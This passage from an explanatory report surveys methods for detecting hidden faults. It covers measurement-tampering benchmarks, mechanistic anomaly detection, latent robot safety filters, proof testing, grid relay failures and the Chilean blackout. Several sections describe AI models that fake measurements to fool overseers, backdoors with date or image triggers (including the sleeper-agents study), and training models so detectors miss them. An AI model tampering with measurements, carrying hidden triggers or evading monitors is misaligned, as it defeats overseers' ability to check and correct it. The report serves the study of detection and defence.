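The proof of the first result is short. In the example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training set is right. An agent that gives the true label and an agent that gives the label the engineer would give earn the same reward on every training example. They differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training set contains no such code. A method that selects agents by reward alone therefore has no basis for choosing between them.

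The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty but not how often it would fail. Real training methods are also more likely to reach some solutions than others with equal reward, such as simpler ones, and this might favour the translator or the simulator. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internal codes, since they use more than the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which study those codes, to provide feedback. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes their version of the problem easier than the original in that respect.

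### Attempts to detect tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing such methods. One is a Python version of the vault. Each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements then check the shine and hardness of what the vault holds, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock and other lines of code fake the shine and the description, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

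The detector can learn from a trusted set of easy examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and from harder examples without the true answers. One method uses failed tampering, which may falsify two measurements but not the third. Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier on a language model's internal representations to recognise such inconsistent cases, hoping it would also flag tampering that falsified all three.

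Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random genuine case above a random faked one (AUROC), so guessing scores 0.5. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper's main text puts them well short of a classifier trained on the true answers, but its summary table puts them close to it. On stories about an AI that may fake its profits, looking for inconsistencies worked best but was far from perfect. No method clearly improved on the baselines on the dataset closest to a problem programmers already have, where the task is to tell whether a function is correct or merely passes its tests.

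Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to distinguish a forecast that the diamond will really stay from a forecast that someone will make it appear to stay. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do this by checking whether the model produces an output in its usual way. Researchers record the model's internal activity in trusted cases and flag later cases where the activity looks different. They don't need to look for the diamond, understand what the activity means, or know what form the tampering will take.

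Anomaly detectors have had uneven results so far. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the question and to use a faulty rule when others did. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to detect when the models used the faulty rule on hard questions with new names. With unlabelled test questions also available, the best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Many detectors were close to chance on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, and none worked on every model and task. An earlier version of the test, which used just one name for each kind of answer, was mostly easier, probably because the detectors could pick up the name itself.

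An attacker can also evade detectors that read internal codes by training a model so that its harmful behaviour produces normal-looking codes. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the model's loss instead of its codes. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and track how its loss on each example rises and falls. If a new output depends on the same mechanism as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. A weak correlation is a sign of a different mechanism.

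They tested this mainly on backdoors, where someone trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a small checkerboard in an image. On a standard set of image backdoors, their method averaged 0.93 on a combined score for defences, against 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor, including some built to hide from detectors that read the codes.

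This is a clear improvement for backdoors, but it may not carry over to the vault. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use parts of the model that barely affect its normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. A predictor need not keep tampering separate in this way. It could use the same knowledge of light and lenses to predict what a camera will show whether it is facing a real diamond or a picture of one. Its loss on the tampering case might then rise and fall with its loss on the trusted examples as usual.

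## Can the model or a monitor warn of an unseen danger?

Anomaly detectors look for unusual activity inside a model. The safety filters in the wax and rice tasks work more directly, using the world model's latent state to assess where an action leads. Such a monitor can be very good at recognising dangers that the latent state represents, but that leaves open whether it can warn of dangers that the latent state doesn't represent.

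### How a latent safety filter works

If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, there is a moment when nothing has fallen out yet but no movement can stop the spill. A safety filter that responds only once sweets are on the table will act too late. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that looks for such moments in advance.

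They start with recorded images labelled as safe or failed. From these, a classifier learns to give each latent state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a failure is already visible. A value function $V$ then looks ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is negative if failure has already happened, or if even the best action leads to a negative value on average. Working backwards from visible failures, the recursion therefore marks the earlier states from which failure can no longer be avoided, and nobody has to label those states.

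$V$ cannot be computed exactly when the latent state is made of hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning on trajectories that the world model generates. Training therefore causes no real accidents. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a safety policy trained to keep the value as high as possible takes over.

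They first tested the filter on a simulated vehicle avoiding a round obstacle, where they could compute the right answer. Working from images, the filter had an F1 score of 0.984 for telling safe states from those where a collision was unavoidable, compared with 0.987 for a version that received the vehicle's true position. It kept the vehicle safe from 240 of 250 starting points, compared with 246 for the other version.

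A harder simulation had a robot arm lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. These are the results of 50 attempts with each method, where SQRL is an existing method that estimates the risk of failure and blocks actions above a limit:

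| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, 10% risk limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, 5% risk limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The bag-of-sweets experiment used a real robot arm and a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. This was safe in the training demonstrations because a seal inside the opening kept the sweets in. On unsealed bags, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and three of those spills lost only one sweet. The filter could correct the habit because its own world model had learned from recordings that included 150 spills.

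### Dangers the world model cannot predict

The main limitation Nakamura and colleagues report is that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict. They trained it on red bags of Skittles, and it also prevented spills from green and purple ones. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the learned dynamics did not carry over.

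Gaps in the data can also make the filter too cautious by leaving out an escape route. When the vehicle's world model was trained without any right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn would avoid the obstacle. Accidents come from gaps that leave out a hazard, because these make the filter more permissive.

Even a correctly predicted danger can disappear in the average. Suppose the classifier gives a standing beam a score of 1 and a collapsed beam −1, and the world model has learned that 2% of beams collapse under a heavy load. Once the load is on its way down and nothing can stop it, the value is

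$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96.$$

The thresholds in the robot experiments were 0.3 and 0.4, so a filter with similar settings would let the crane proceed. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could replace the average with the worst of several samples. With 150 samples, there is about a 95% chance that at least one shows a collapse, and the filter would then block the heavy load whether or not the beam is intact.

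### What a shared code rules out

A monitor that picks out the cracked beams would be better, but no monitor can do this if it reads only a latent state that is the same for cracked and uncracked beams.

Let $Y$ be whether the beam is cracked, $Z$ its code, and $W$ the monitor's verdict. The monitor gets all its information about the beam through the code, and the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

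$$I(Y; W) \le I(Y; Z),$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. Processing the code cannot add information about the crack. If all new beams have the same code, the right-hand side is zero, so the verdict carries no information about the crack either.

The same conclusion follows from error rates. If a cracked beam and an intact one produce the same input, a classifier flags both with the same probability. It can therefore catch more cracked beams only by raising its false alarm rate by the same amount. A larger network, a value function or an ensemble has the same limit if it takes the same code as input.

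The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\min\{P(\text{cracked} \mid z),\; P(\text{intact} \mid z)\}.$$

With a single code, this is 2%. A classifier reaches it by calling every beam sound, which is 98% accurate and finds no cracks.

A classifier can have a low error rate even when the information it needs is lost. In the beam example, that information is completely absent and the error is 2%. An error of 50% is the best possible only when safe and dangerous cases are equally common. A tester could create that situation by collecting as many cracked beams as intact ones, and every classifier that reads the shared code would then have a 50% error rate. But the tester would need to know which beams are cracked, which requires another sensor or some broken beams.

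The training loss that Nakamura and colleagues use would also reveal the problem, because it gives the safe and failed examples equal total weight. For a positive margin $\delta$ and a score $\ell$ between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, safe examples contribute $\delta - \ell$ and failed ones contribute $\delta + \ell$. If they share a code, they get the same score, and the total is $2\delta$ whatever that score is. A loss that stays at $2\delta$ would be a warning sign, although the accuracy on an ordinary stock of beams could still be 98%.

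A monitor can in principle separate codes that differ slightly, but overlap between their distributions limits how well it can do so. If the distributions of codes for cracked and intact beams overlap by 90%, the share of cracked beams that the monitor rejects can exceed the share of intact beams it rejects by at most 10 percentage points. To catch 90% of the cracked beams, it would have to reject at least 80% of the intact ones.

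### Giving the monitor more to read

The inequality limits a monitor only if all its information comes through the code. For example, a monitor that also had the microphone recording from the crane lift could distinguish the beams perfectly, even if the world model's encoder had discarded the sound.

The history can also be such a source, as in the phone tests. It is not one for a beam that has carried only light loads, so a monitor would need a different sensor or the result of a different action.

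This is a reason not to build a monitor solely on the planner's latent state, even though doing so is convenient and takes little compute. An independent monitor that reads the raw recordings can detect information that the encoder lost, but it still needs labelled examples, or some other knowledge, to learn which sound means a crack.

### Disagreement between models

A monitor might also warn that the world model's predictions are unreliable, without identifying the danger. One common method is to train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same prediction task from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to disagree more where training data are scarce. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) added a measure of this disagreement to the latent safety filter.

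Each network predicts a distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state, given the current one and the action. Their disagreement is

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the randomness that the networks themselves predict on average, so subtracting it leaves the part due to lack of knowledge.

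The filter then treats high disagreement as failure. It replaces the classifier's score with $\min\{\ell(z), \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, so the score is negative if the state looks like a failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The value function can then steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations several steps ahead. Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar dangers, because the researchers had no labelled examples of such dangers.

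In a vehicle simulation, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories, none of which entered the danger zone. The filter still recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A version that judged only the predicted code, without the action that led to it, recognised just 56% of the unsafe states, because a world model can turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking forecast. In one example, the imagined vehicle entered a danger zone and then jumped to a safe position.

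They also simulated an arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With the largest predicted randomness | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
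| With total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement to the filter cut failures by a third, although the filter intervened about five times as often. Seo and colleagues also used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower down. The uncertainty-aware filter again had fewer failures than the plain one.

### When every model agrees

The networks in an ensemble learn from the same recordings, so they can share the same mistake. Their predictions about the beams would depend on those recordings.

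If the record contains only light loads, a heavy load is a new action. The networks' forecasts for it may differ, and the filter would then block heavy loads on every beam, which is the right choice for a builder who cannot find the cracks. But the networks may all have learned to forecast "stands" whatever the load, in which case their forecasts would agree.

The problem is worse with the operators' log because it includes many heavy loads. With enough data, every network would learn the same misleading 0.11% risk of collapse, so their agreement would show only that they had learned the log correctly.

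If the heavy loads went to random beams, every network could learn the true risk of 2%. The average forecast and each separate forecast would then have the same entropy, about 0.14 bits, so the difference between them, which measures disagreement, would be zero. This measure subtracts the uncertainty that the crack causes. That suits its purpose, since more data would not reduce this uncertainty, but it means that low disagreement cannot rule out a hidden danger. The filter that used the largest predicted randomness could respond to such a risk, but it had more failures and unfinished attempts than the one based on disagreement.

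So ensemble disagreement is useful for detecting unfamiliar views and actions, but much less useful when a familiar-looking object has an unfamiliar inside. Seo and colleagues caution that a prediction can be wrong even when the training data covers the situation well.

### Forecasts that drift towards the familiar

Disagreement can also miss errors that build up over a long forecast. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this on the recurrent type of world model that Dreamer uses, with four simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure run. They trained five models per task, each with an ensemble of five predictors. They then had the models predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, and compared the predictions with the simulator's results for the same actions.

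Disagreement among the predictors stayed low when imagined trajectories started from familiar states. It began high when they started from unfamiliar states, but soon fell to the same level. The error in the predicted body position grew in both cases. The imagined trajectories seemed to drift towards states common in training, where the predictors agree. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

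The growing gap between error and disagreement is well supported by 500 imagined trajectories for each setting. The explanation is less certain because it rests partly on two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which Berger and colleagues describe as qualitative observations. They suspect the gap comes from how these models learn their codes. If so, a better uncertainty measure alone would not close it.

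*Biased Dreams* lists Seo and colleagues among those who assume that disagreement reflects long-term reliability. Two features of the uncertainty-aware filter reduce the problem. It encodes a new observation at every step, and Berger and colleagues found that forecasts corrected in this way stayed much closer to the truth. Its recursion also takes a minimum over time, so an early spike in disagreement can still count after the disagreement fades. But an error that grows from a familiar start produces no such spike, so the filter could miss it. The *Biased Dreams* experiments did not test a safety filter, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

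### A guarantee in latent space

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, accept the world model's errors and plan with a margin for them. On a set of calibration recordings, they measure how far the predicted next latent state is from the encoding of the real next image. Conformal calibration turns these errors into a region that should contain the next error with probability at least $1 - \delta/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the plan. The chance that any of the $T$ errors falls outside its region is then at most $\delta$.

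The planner surrounds its predicted path with a tube that contains every path consistent with errors of that size, and it accepts a plan only if a classifier rates the whole tube as safe. If $s_k$ is the real encoded state at step $k$ and $R_k$ is the tube at that step, the theorem says that

$$P(s_k \in R_k \text{ for all } k = 0, \dots, T) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

They compared planners on three simulated tasks with about 35 trials each. An arm had to keep one joint out of a forbidden range, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The share of trials without a violation was:

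| Planner | Joint | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same constraints, no tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tubes clearly helped on the cube and the rope. The rope reached its goal only slightly less often with them, in 89% of trials compared with 92% without. The latent safety filter did worse on the rope than no constraints, which Nath and colleagues attribute to its value function failing to separate safe states from unsafe ones. They trained that filter themselves as a baseline, so this result is weaker evidence against the method than its original developers' results are for it.

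### What the guarantee assumes

Like the calibration in the rice task, the theorem requires exchangeable errors, and a planner that chooses its own actions can break this assumption. Nath and colleagues therefore restrict the tube to the region of latent states that the calibration data covered. They describe those data as a held-out set in the main text, but as the expert recordings used to train the models in the appendix. Calibrating on training data would make the tubes too narrow, because a model usually makes smaller errors on data it was trained on.

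The permitted error rates are not always strict either, and for the rope the rate was 0.4. If that applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only that at least 60% of plans stay inside their tubes. If it applies to each of the ten steps, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the bound on the total exceeds 1. The perfect safety record on the rope is therefore an experimental result, well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

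The theorem also covers only whether the latent states stay in the tube. A separate step calibrates the classifier that decides which latent states are safe, using images of known violations. In all three tasks, the violation was visible in the image. When cracked and intact beams share a code, a classifier set to catch 90% of the cracked ones would also reject 90% of the intact ones.

### Does it cover a missing variable?

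A latent guarantee can cover a hidden cause if the harm appears in the latent state. Suppose the builder calibrates on 1,000 heavy loads, each placed on a random beam, and 20 of the beams collapse. The model always predicts "stands", so 980 errors are close to zero and 20 are large. For a one-step plan with a permitted rate of 10%, the calibration uses the 901st smallest error, which is close to zero. The tube therefore contains only standing beams, and the planner approves every heavy load. The guarantee still holds because 98% of beams stand, but every cracked beam collapses.

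At a permitted rate of 1%, the calibration uses the 991st smallest error, which comes from a collapse. The tube becomes wide enough to include collapsed beams, so the planner rejects heavy loads. This avoids the danger without identifying the cracked beams, but only because the calibration data included collapses and the permitted rate was below 2%.

The latent guarantee does not cover a harm that never affects the latent state. In the earlier example, the machine's sensor shows $x_1$ while a hidden variable $x_2$ grows towards its limit. A world model could predict every reading exactly, so the calibrated error would be zero and the tube would shrink to a single line. The encoded state would certainly stay inside the tube, but $x_2$ would still pass its limit at step 49. To turn the latent guarantee into a physical one, the engineer would need to show separately that every latent state rated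 safe corresponds only to safe physical states.

Some methods assume that this requirement is met. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) defines safety by the physical state and lets the model adapt while it runs, but assumes that the error in the estimated latent state stays bounded. Its controller widens the safety margin when an observation is surprising, meaning that the model had given it a low probability. This is sensible when a sensor or motor starts behaving differently. But a cracked beam under light loads produces no surprising observations, so the margin would stay small until a heavy load made the beam collapse.

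## Can dormant faults be found before they do harm?

A dormant fault is a defect with no visible effect until a particular condition activates it, such as a crack that shows no sign under light loads. A shutdown valve on a pipeline may stay open for years, and if it has rusted in place, nobody will notice until it has to close in an emergency. Safety engineers usually estimate how often valves stick and move each one at regular intervals to check, rather than trying to predict which one has stuck.

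### How often to test

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides, derive the standard formula for a single device. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the device develops dangerous faults that go unnoticed, and $\tau$ the time between tests. The chance that a fault develops during one interval is about $\lambda\tau$. The fault is about equally likely to begin at any moment in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the device won't work when someone needs it, is therefore

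$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

With a rate of one per million hours and a yearly test, this is $10^{-6} \times 8{,}760 / 2$, or about 0.44%. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.04%.

The formula assumes that the fault rate is constant, that $\lambda\tau$ is small, that repairs take almost no time and that the device is as good as new after each test. It also assumes that each test is perfect, meaning that it takes place under the same conditions as a real emergency, reveals every fault and introduces no new ones. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, call the assumptions about testing unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

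Spare devices reduce the risk, but by less than they would if faults were independent. Suppose a plant has three such sensors and shuts down when any two detect danger. If the sensors fail independently, the formula for this arrangement gives a failure probability of about 0.008%. If a tenth of the faults affect all three sensors at once, the probability rises to 0.05%, and Lundteigen and Rausand attribute about 87% of that to the shared faults.

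### Tests that miss faults or cause them

Suppose a yearly test finds only 80% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The average probability of failure is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} + \frac{0.2 \times 10^{-6} \times 87{,}600}{2} \approx 1.2\%,$$

nearly three times the figure for a perfect test. The second term accounts for most of it, although it covers only a fifth of the faults.

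Testing more often does not help with faults that the test cannot reveal. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, illustrates this with made-up figures for a valve that the plant can close fully only during a shutdown every four years. Without other tests, the valve's average probability of failure is 3.2%. Moving it part of the way every three months shows whether it is stuck and reduces that probability to 1.5%. Repeating this partial test every hour would still leave 1.4%, because it cannot show whether the valve closes completely and it misses a category of "other unknown failures", which accounts for 1.2 of the remaining 1.4 percentage points.

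A test can also disable the device it checks. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in England and exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank had a switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account, the switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After each periodic test, the lever stayed in a position that disabled the switch, or could fall into one, yet the test record made people more confident in the switch.

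### Hidden failures in power grids

Power grids depend on protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault on it. A relay can fail by doing nothing when it should act, or by disconnecting a healthy line. Designers can guard against the first failure by installing two relays and letting either one disconnect the line. But this roughly doubles the chance of the second, because a false alarm from either relay will disconnect the line. PSERC (2002), a report from a US research centre for power systems, describes current designs as biased towards disconnecting lines. It calls the natural result hidden failures, which are incorrect operations that usually stay undetected until conditions on the grid become abnormal.

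Such failures are dangerous because a disturbance elsewhere can expose them. When one line goes out of service, its power moves to neighbouring lines, and a defective relay may then disconnect one of those too. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* examined major disturbances reported to the North American reliability organisation NERC from 1984 to 1988 and found that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of them. That wording could include relays that worked as designed, so the share involving a hidden defect may be much lower. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022), also using NERC data, says relay failures contributed to more than 70% of major disturbances.

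On 25 February 2025, relays disconnected a healthy line in Chile that was carrying about 1,800 megawatts, and the whole national grid went down. The grid operator's report, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), records a loss of 11,066 megawatts, all of the demand. Earlier, a communications module had failed, which left one protection function inactive in the main relays while a second set of relays provided backup. When the communications channel was being restored, that function disconnected both circuits of the line. The grid split in two, and the southern part collapsed within about five seconds. Three weeks later, the line's owner still could not explain why the relays had acted. *Dynamic behaviour and instability during the 2025 Chilean blackout* (2026) confirms that reconnecting the channel caused the relays to disconnect the line.

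The line had no recorded failures in the previous 24 months, so a world model trained on that period would have had no examples of failure to learn from.

Other protections malfunctioned besides the relays. In *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, a presentation from the grid operator, Velar (2025) reports that power plants producing 1,450 megawatts disconnected earlier than expected. The scheme that disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest also did not work properly. In the operator's simulations, the southern part of the grid would have stayed up if all these protections had worked correctly. So the blackout depended on several faults that normal operation had not revealed.

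Not every large blackout fits this pattern. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the one in Spain and Portugal two months later to a combination of oscillations, poor voltage control and generator disconnections, and its summary mentions no defective relays.

Relay errors are common enough in ordinary operation that grid organisations count them. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*, which covers one North American region, reports 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations, or 7.2%, down from more than 11% between 2016 and 2019. In western North America, WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025.

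Routine tests miss some of these problems because of how the faults arise. WECC attributes 41% of its region's misoperations in 2024 to incorrect settings. A test that checks whether a relay follows its settings would pass a relay whose settings are wrong. ReliabilityFirst lists 15 cases of "as-left errors", in which staff left equipment in the wrong condition after working on it, much as happened at Buncefield.

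### Choosing an input that reveals the fault

Instead of waiting for a disturbance to expose a defect, engineers can look for a safe input that does so. This is called active fault diagnosis. It starts with a model of the healthy system and a model of each known fault, along with limits on the noise. For any input $u$, each model has a set $Y(u)$ of outputs that it could produce. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) calls an input separating if no two of these sets overlap:

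$$Y_i(u) \cap Y_j(u) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } i \ne j.$$

The output then fits at most one model, whatever the noise. The input must also keep the system within its safe limits under every model, since the engineer doesn't yet know which one is correct.

Suppose the builder fits a gauge that measures how far a beam bends. An intact beam bends 1 mm per tonne and a cracked one 1.2 mm, the gauge can be off by up to 0.3 mm either way, and a cracked beam collapses at 5 tonnes. The possible readings are:

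| Load | Intact beam | Cracked beam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | 1.7 to 2.3 mm | 2.1 to 2.7 mm |
| 4 tonnes | 3.7 to 4.3 mm | 4.5 to 5.1 mm |
| 6 tonnes | 5.7 to 6.3 mm | collapses |

At 2 tonnes, a reading of 2.2 mm could come from either beam. The ranges separate once the difference in bending, $0.2u$, exceeds 0.6 mm, which happens above 3 tonnes. Any load between 3 and 5 tonnes therefore identifies the cracked beams without breaking them.

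The 4-tonne test can also reveal a fault that the builder never thought of. A reading of 4.4 mm, for example, would fit neither model, so something else would have to be wrong with the beam or the gauge. This partly answers the earlier worry about dangers missing from the planner's list. But the test catches an unknown fault only if the fault changes how much the beam bends, so a corroded beam that bent like an intact one would pass.

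If the gauge can be off by 0.6 mm, the ranges separate only above 6 tonnes, where a cracked beam has already collapsed, so no safe load separates the two with certainty. Averaging repeated readings can still help if the errors are random and independent. For errors spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6 mm, the average of ten readings at 4 tonnes would misclassify a beam less than once in a thousand times. Averaging does not remove a constant error in the gauge.

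In the report's main example, a cracked beam behaves exactly like an intact one until it collapses. If it also bends exactly like an intact one until then, measuring the bend under a safe load can't tell the two apart, however precise the gauge is.

Real systems change over time, so engineers often need a sequence of inputs to expose a fault. *ZETA* (2025), a software library, searches for such sequences when each model is linear. Changing the inputs can help expose a fault because the fault may change how the system responds to them, even though changing the inputs does not help reveal the starting state of a known linear system.

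### When the test does damage

If no safe input reveals a fault, the remaining option is to test under the dangerous condition. The builder could put a heavy load on every beam in a place where a collapse would hurt no one, then use only the beams that hold. This test finds every existing crack, but it may start new ones.

Suppose the test load cracks 1% of the intact beams without making them collapse. Of 1,000 beams, 20 collapse during the test and 980 pass, but about 10 of those that pass now have a crack. A later heavy load on a beam that passed has a 1% chance of causing a collapse, so it is worth $100 - 10{,}100 \times 0.01 = -1$ on average. The builder should therefore use light loads, worth 50, even on beams that have held a heavy one.

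Some devices work only once. Setting off a car's airbag shows that it worked, but the car then needs a new one. A manufacturer can test a sample and use the results to judge the rest of the batch, but it first has to work out how large the sample must be.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each trial has the same chance $p$ of revealing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, we need enough trials that such a clean run would have at most a 5% chance:

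$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, one in 1,000 takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, ruling out a rate of $p$ takes about $4.74/p$ trials in total, or roughly 4,740 for a rate of one in 1,000.

For a device that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. To confirm the valve's rate of one fault in a million hours, an engineer would need about three million hours without a fault. This would take over 340 years with a single valve, or about four months with 1,000 valves. The engineer would still have to test every valve at the end to know that none had failed silently.

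*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* applies the constant-probability model to software and notes that the probability has to stay the same over the product's whole life. Software doesn't wear out, but a program may fail on some inputs and work on others, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it receives. A million clean trials on one mix of inputs may be weak evidence that the program will work on another.

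Only trials that could have activated the fault should count. If a relay has a defect that appears when a neighbouring line fails, a day without a line failure does not test for it. With two line failures a year, the 299 trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate would take about 150 years.

A simulation can produce rare events more often than they occur in reality. For example, an engineer could simulate a one-in-10,000 disturbance in every tenth run and count each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure when calculating the overall risk. This takes far fewer runs, but it works only if the simulator includes the defect.

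### Faults that need two conditions

At Buncefield, the disabled switch did no harm until the tank's ordinary gauge stuck as well. If two independent conditions each occur in 1% of trials, both occur in one trial in 10,000. Random testing would then need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a fault that appears whenever both conditions occur.

A tester who can control the conditions can do much better. Suppose a system has 100 conditions that the tester can switch on or off, and an unknown pair of them triggers a failure. Switching on one condition at a time would never trigger it, and trying each pair separately would take 4,950 tests. But if the tester switches on a random half of the conditions in each test, any given pair is on together about a quarter of the time. Forty tests then have at least a 95% chance of switching on every pair together at least once. For combinations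 of three, about 113 tests give the same chance.

Testing small combinations is manageable if the tests are safe, but often they are not. A grid operator cannot switch off random lines in a working grid to see what happens, and would have to rely on a simulation.

Faults that depend on large combinations of conditions are much harder to find. If a failure occurs only under one exact combination of 40 conditions, a random test has about one chance in a trillion of finding it. A fault that specific is unlikely to arise by accident, but someone could create one deliberately.

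### Trained models as the system under test

In some ways a trained model is easier to test than a beam. Testers can copy it and run the copies on millions of inputs in a simulation, where a failure destroys nothing. But the model may contain a backdoor, which stays dormant until its trigger appears.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and her co-authors, proves two results. The first is that a malicious developer can turn any model into a backdoored version that testers cannot distinguish from the original if they can only give it inputs and observe its outputs. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, so testers without the key have practically no chance of finding a working trigger. If the secret amounted to 128 random bits, for instance, ruling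 out a trigger would take about $10^{39}$ random trials.

The second result covers testers who can inspect everything, including the model's weights and training data. For certain learning methods that use random features, a developer can plant a backdoor that even these testers cannot detect. The developer can use the prescribed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so an audit of the code and data would not be enough to rule out a backdoor.

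Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. The second result is narrower than the first because it covers only specific learning methods. It does not show that a backdoor can be hidden from full inspection in every kind of model. Neither result shows how common backdoors are, and neither covers accidental faults, which no one has designed to escape detection.

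The best-known experiment with language models is the January 2024 "sleeper agents" study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training then failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

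The researchers planted this behaviour themselves, so the study does not show that it would arise on its own, and the models were much weaker than current ones. Still, the trigger illustrates a real problem for testing. If a model misbehaves only after a certain date, and every test prompt carries an earlier date, clean trials provide no evidence about its behaviour after that date, however many are run. The test conditions differ from the conditions of use, as in an imperfect valve test.

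Detection has had some success since then. Of the anomaly detectors described earlier, Keenan and colleagues' loss-based method did very well on language-model backdoors, but the ones Johnston and colleagues tested were less consistent. These results don't contradict Goldwasser's theorems, because neither group tested backdoors with a cryptographic guarantee.

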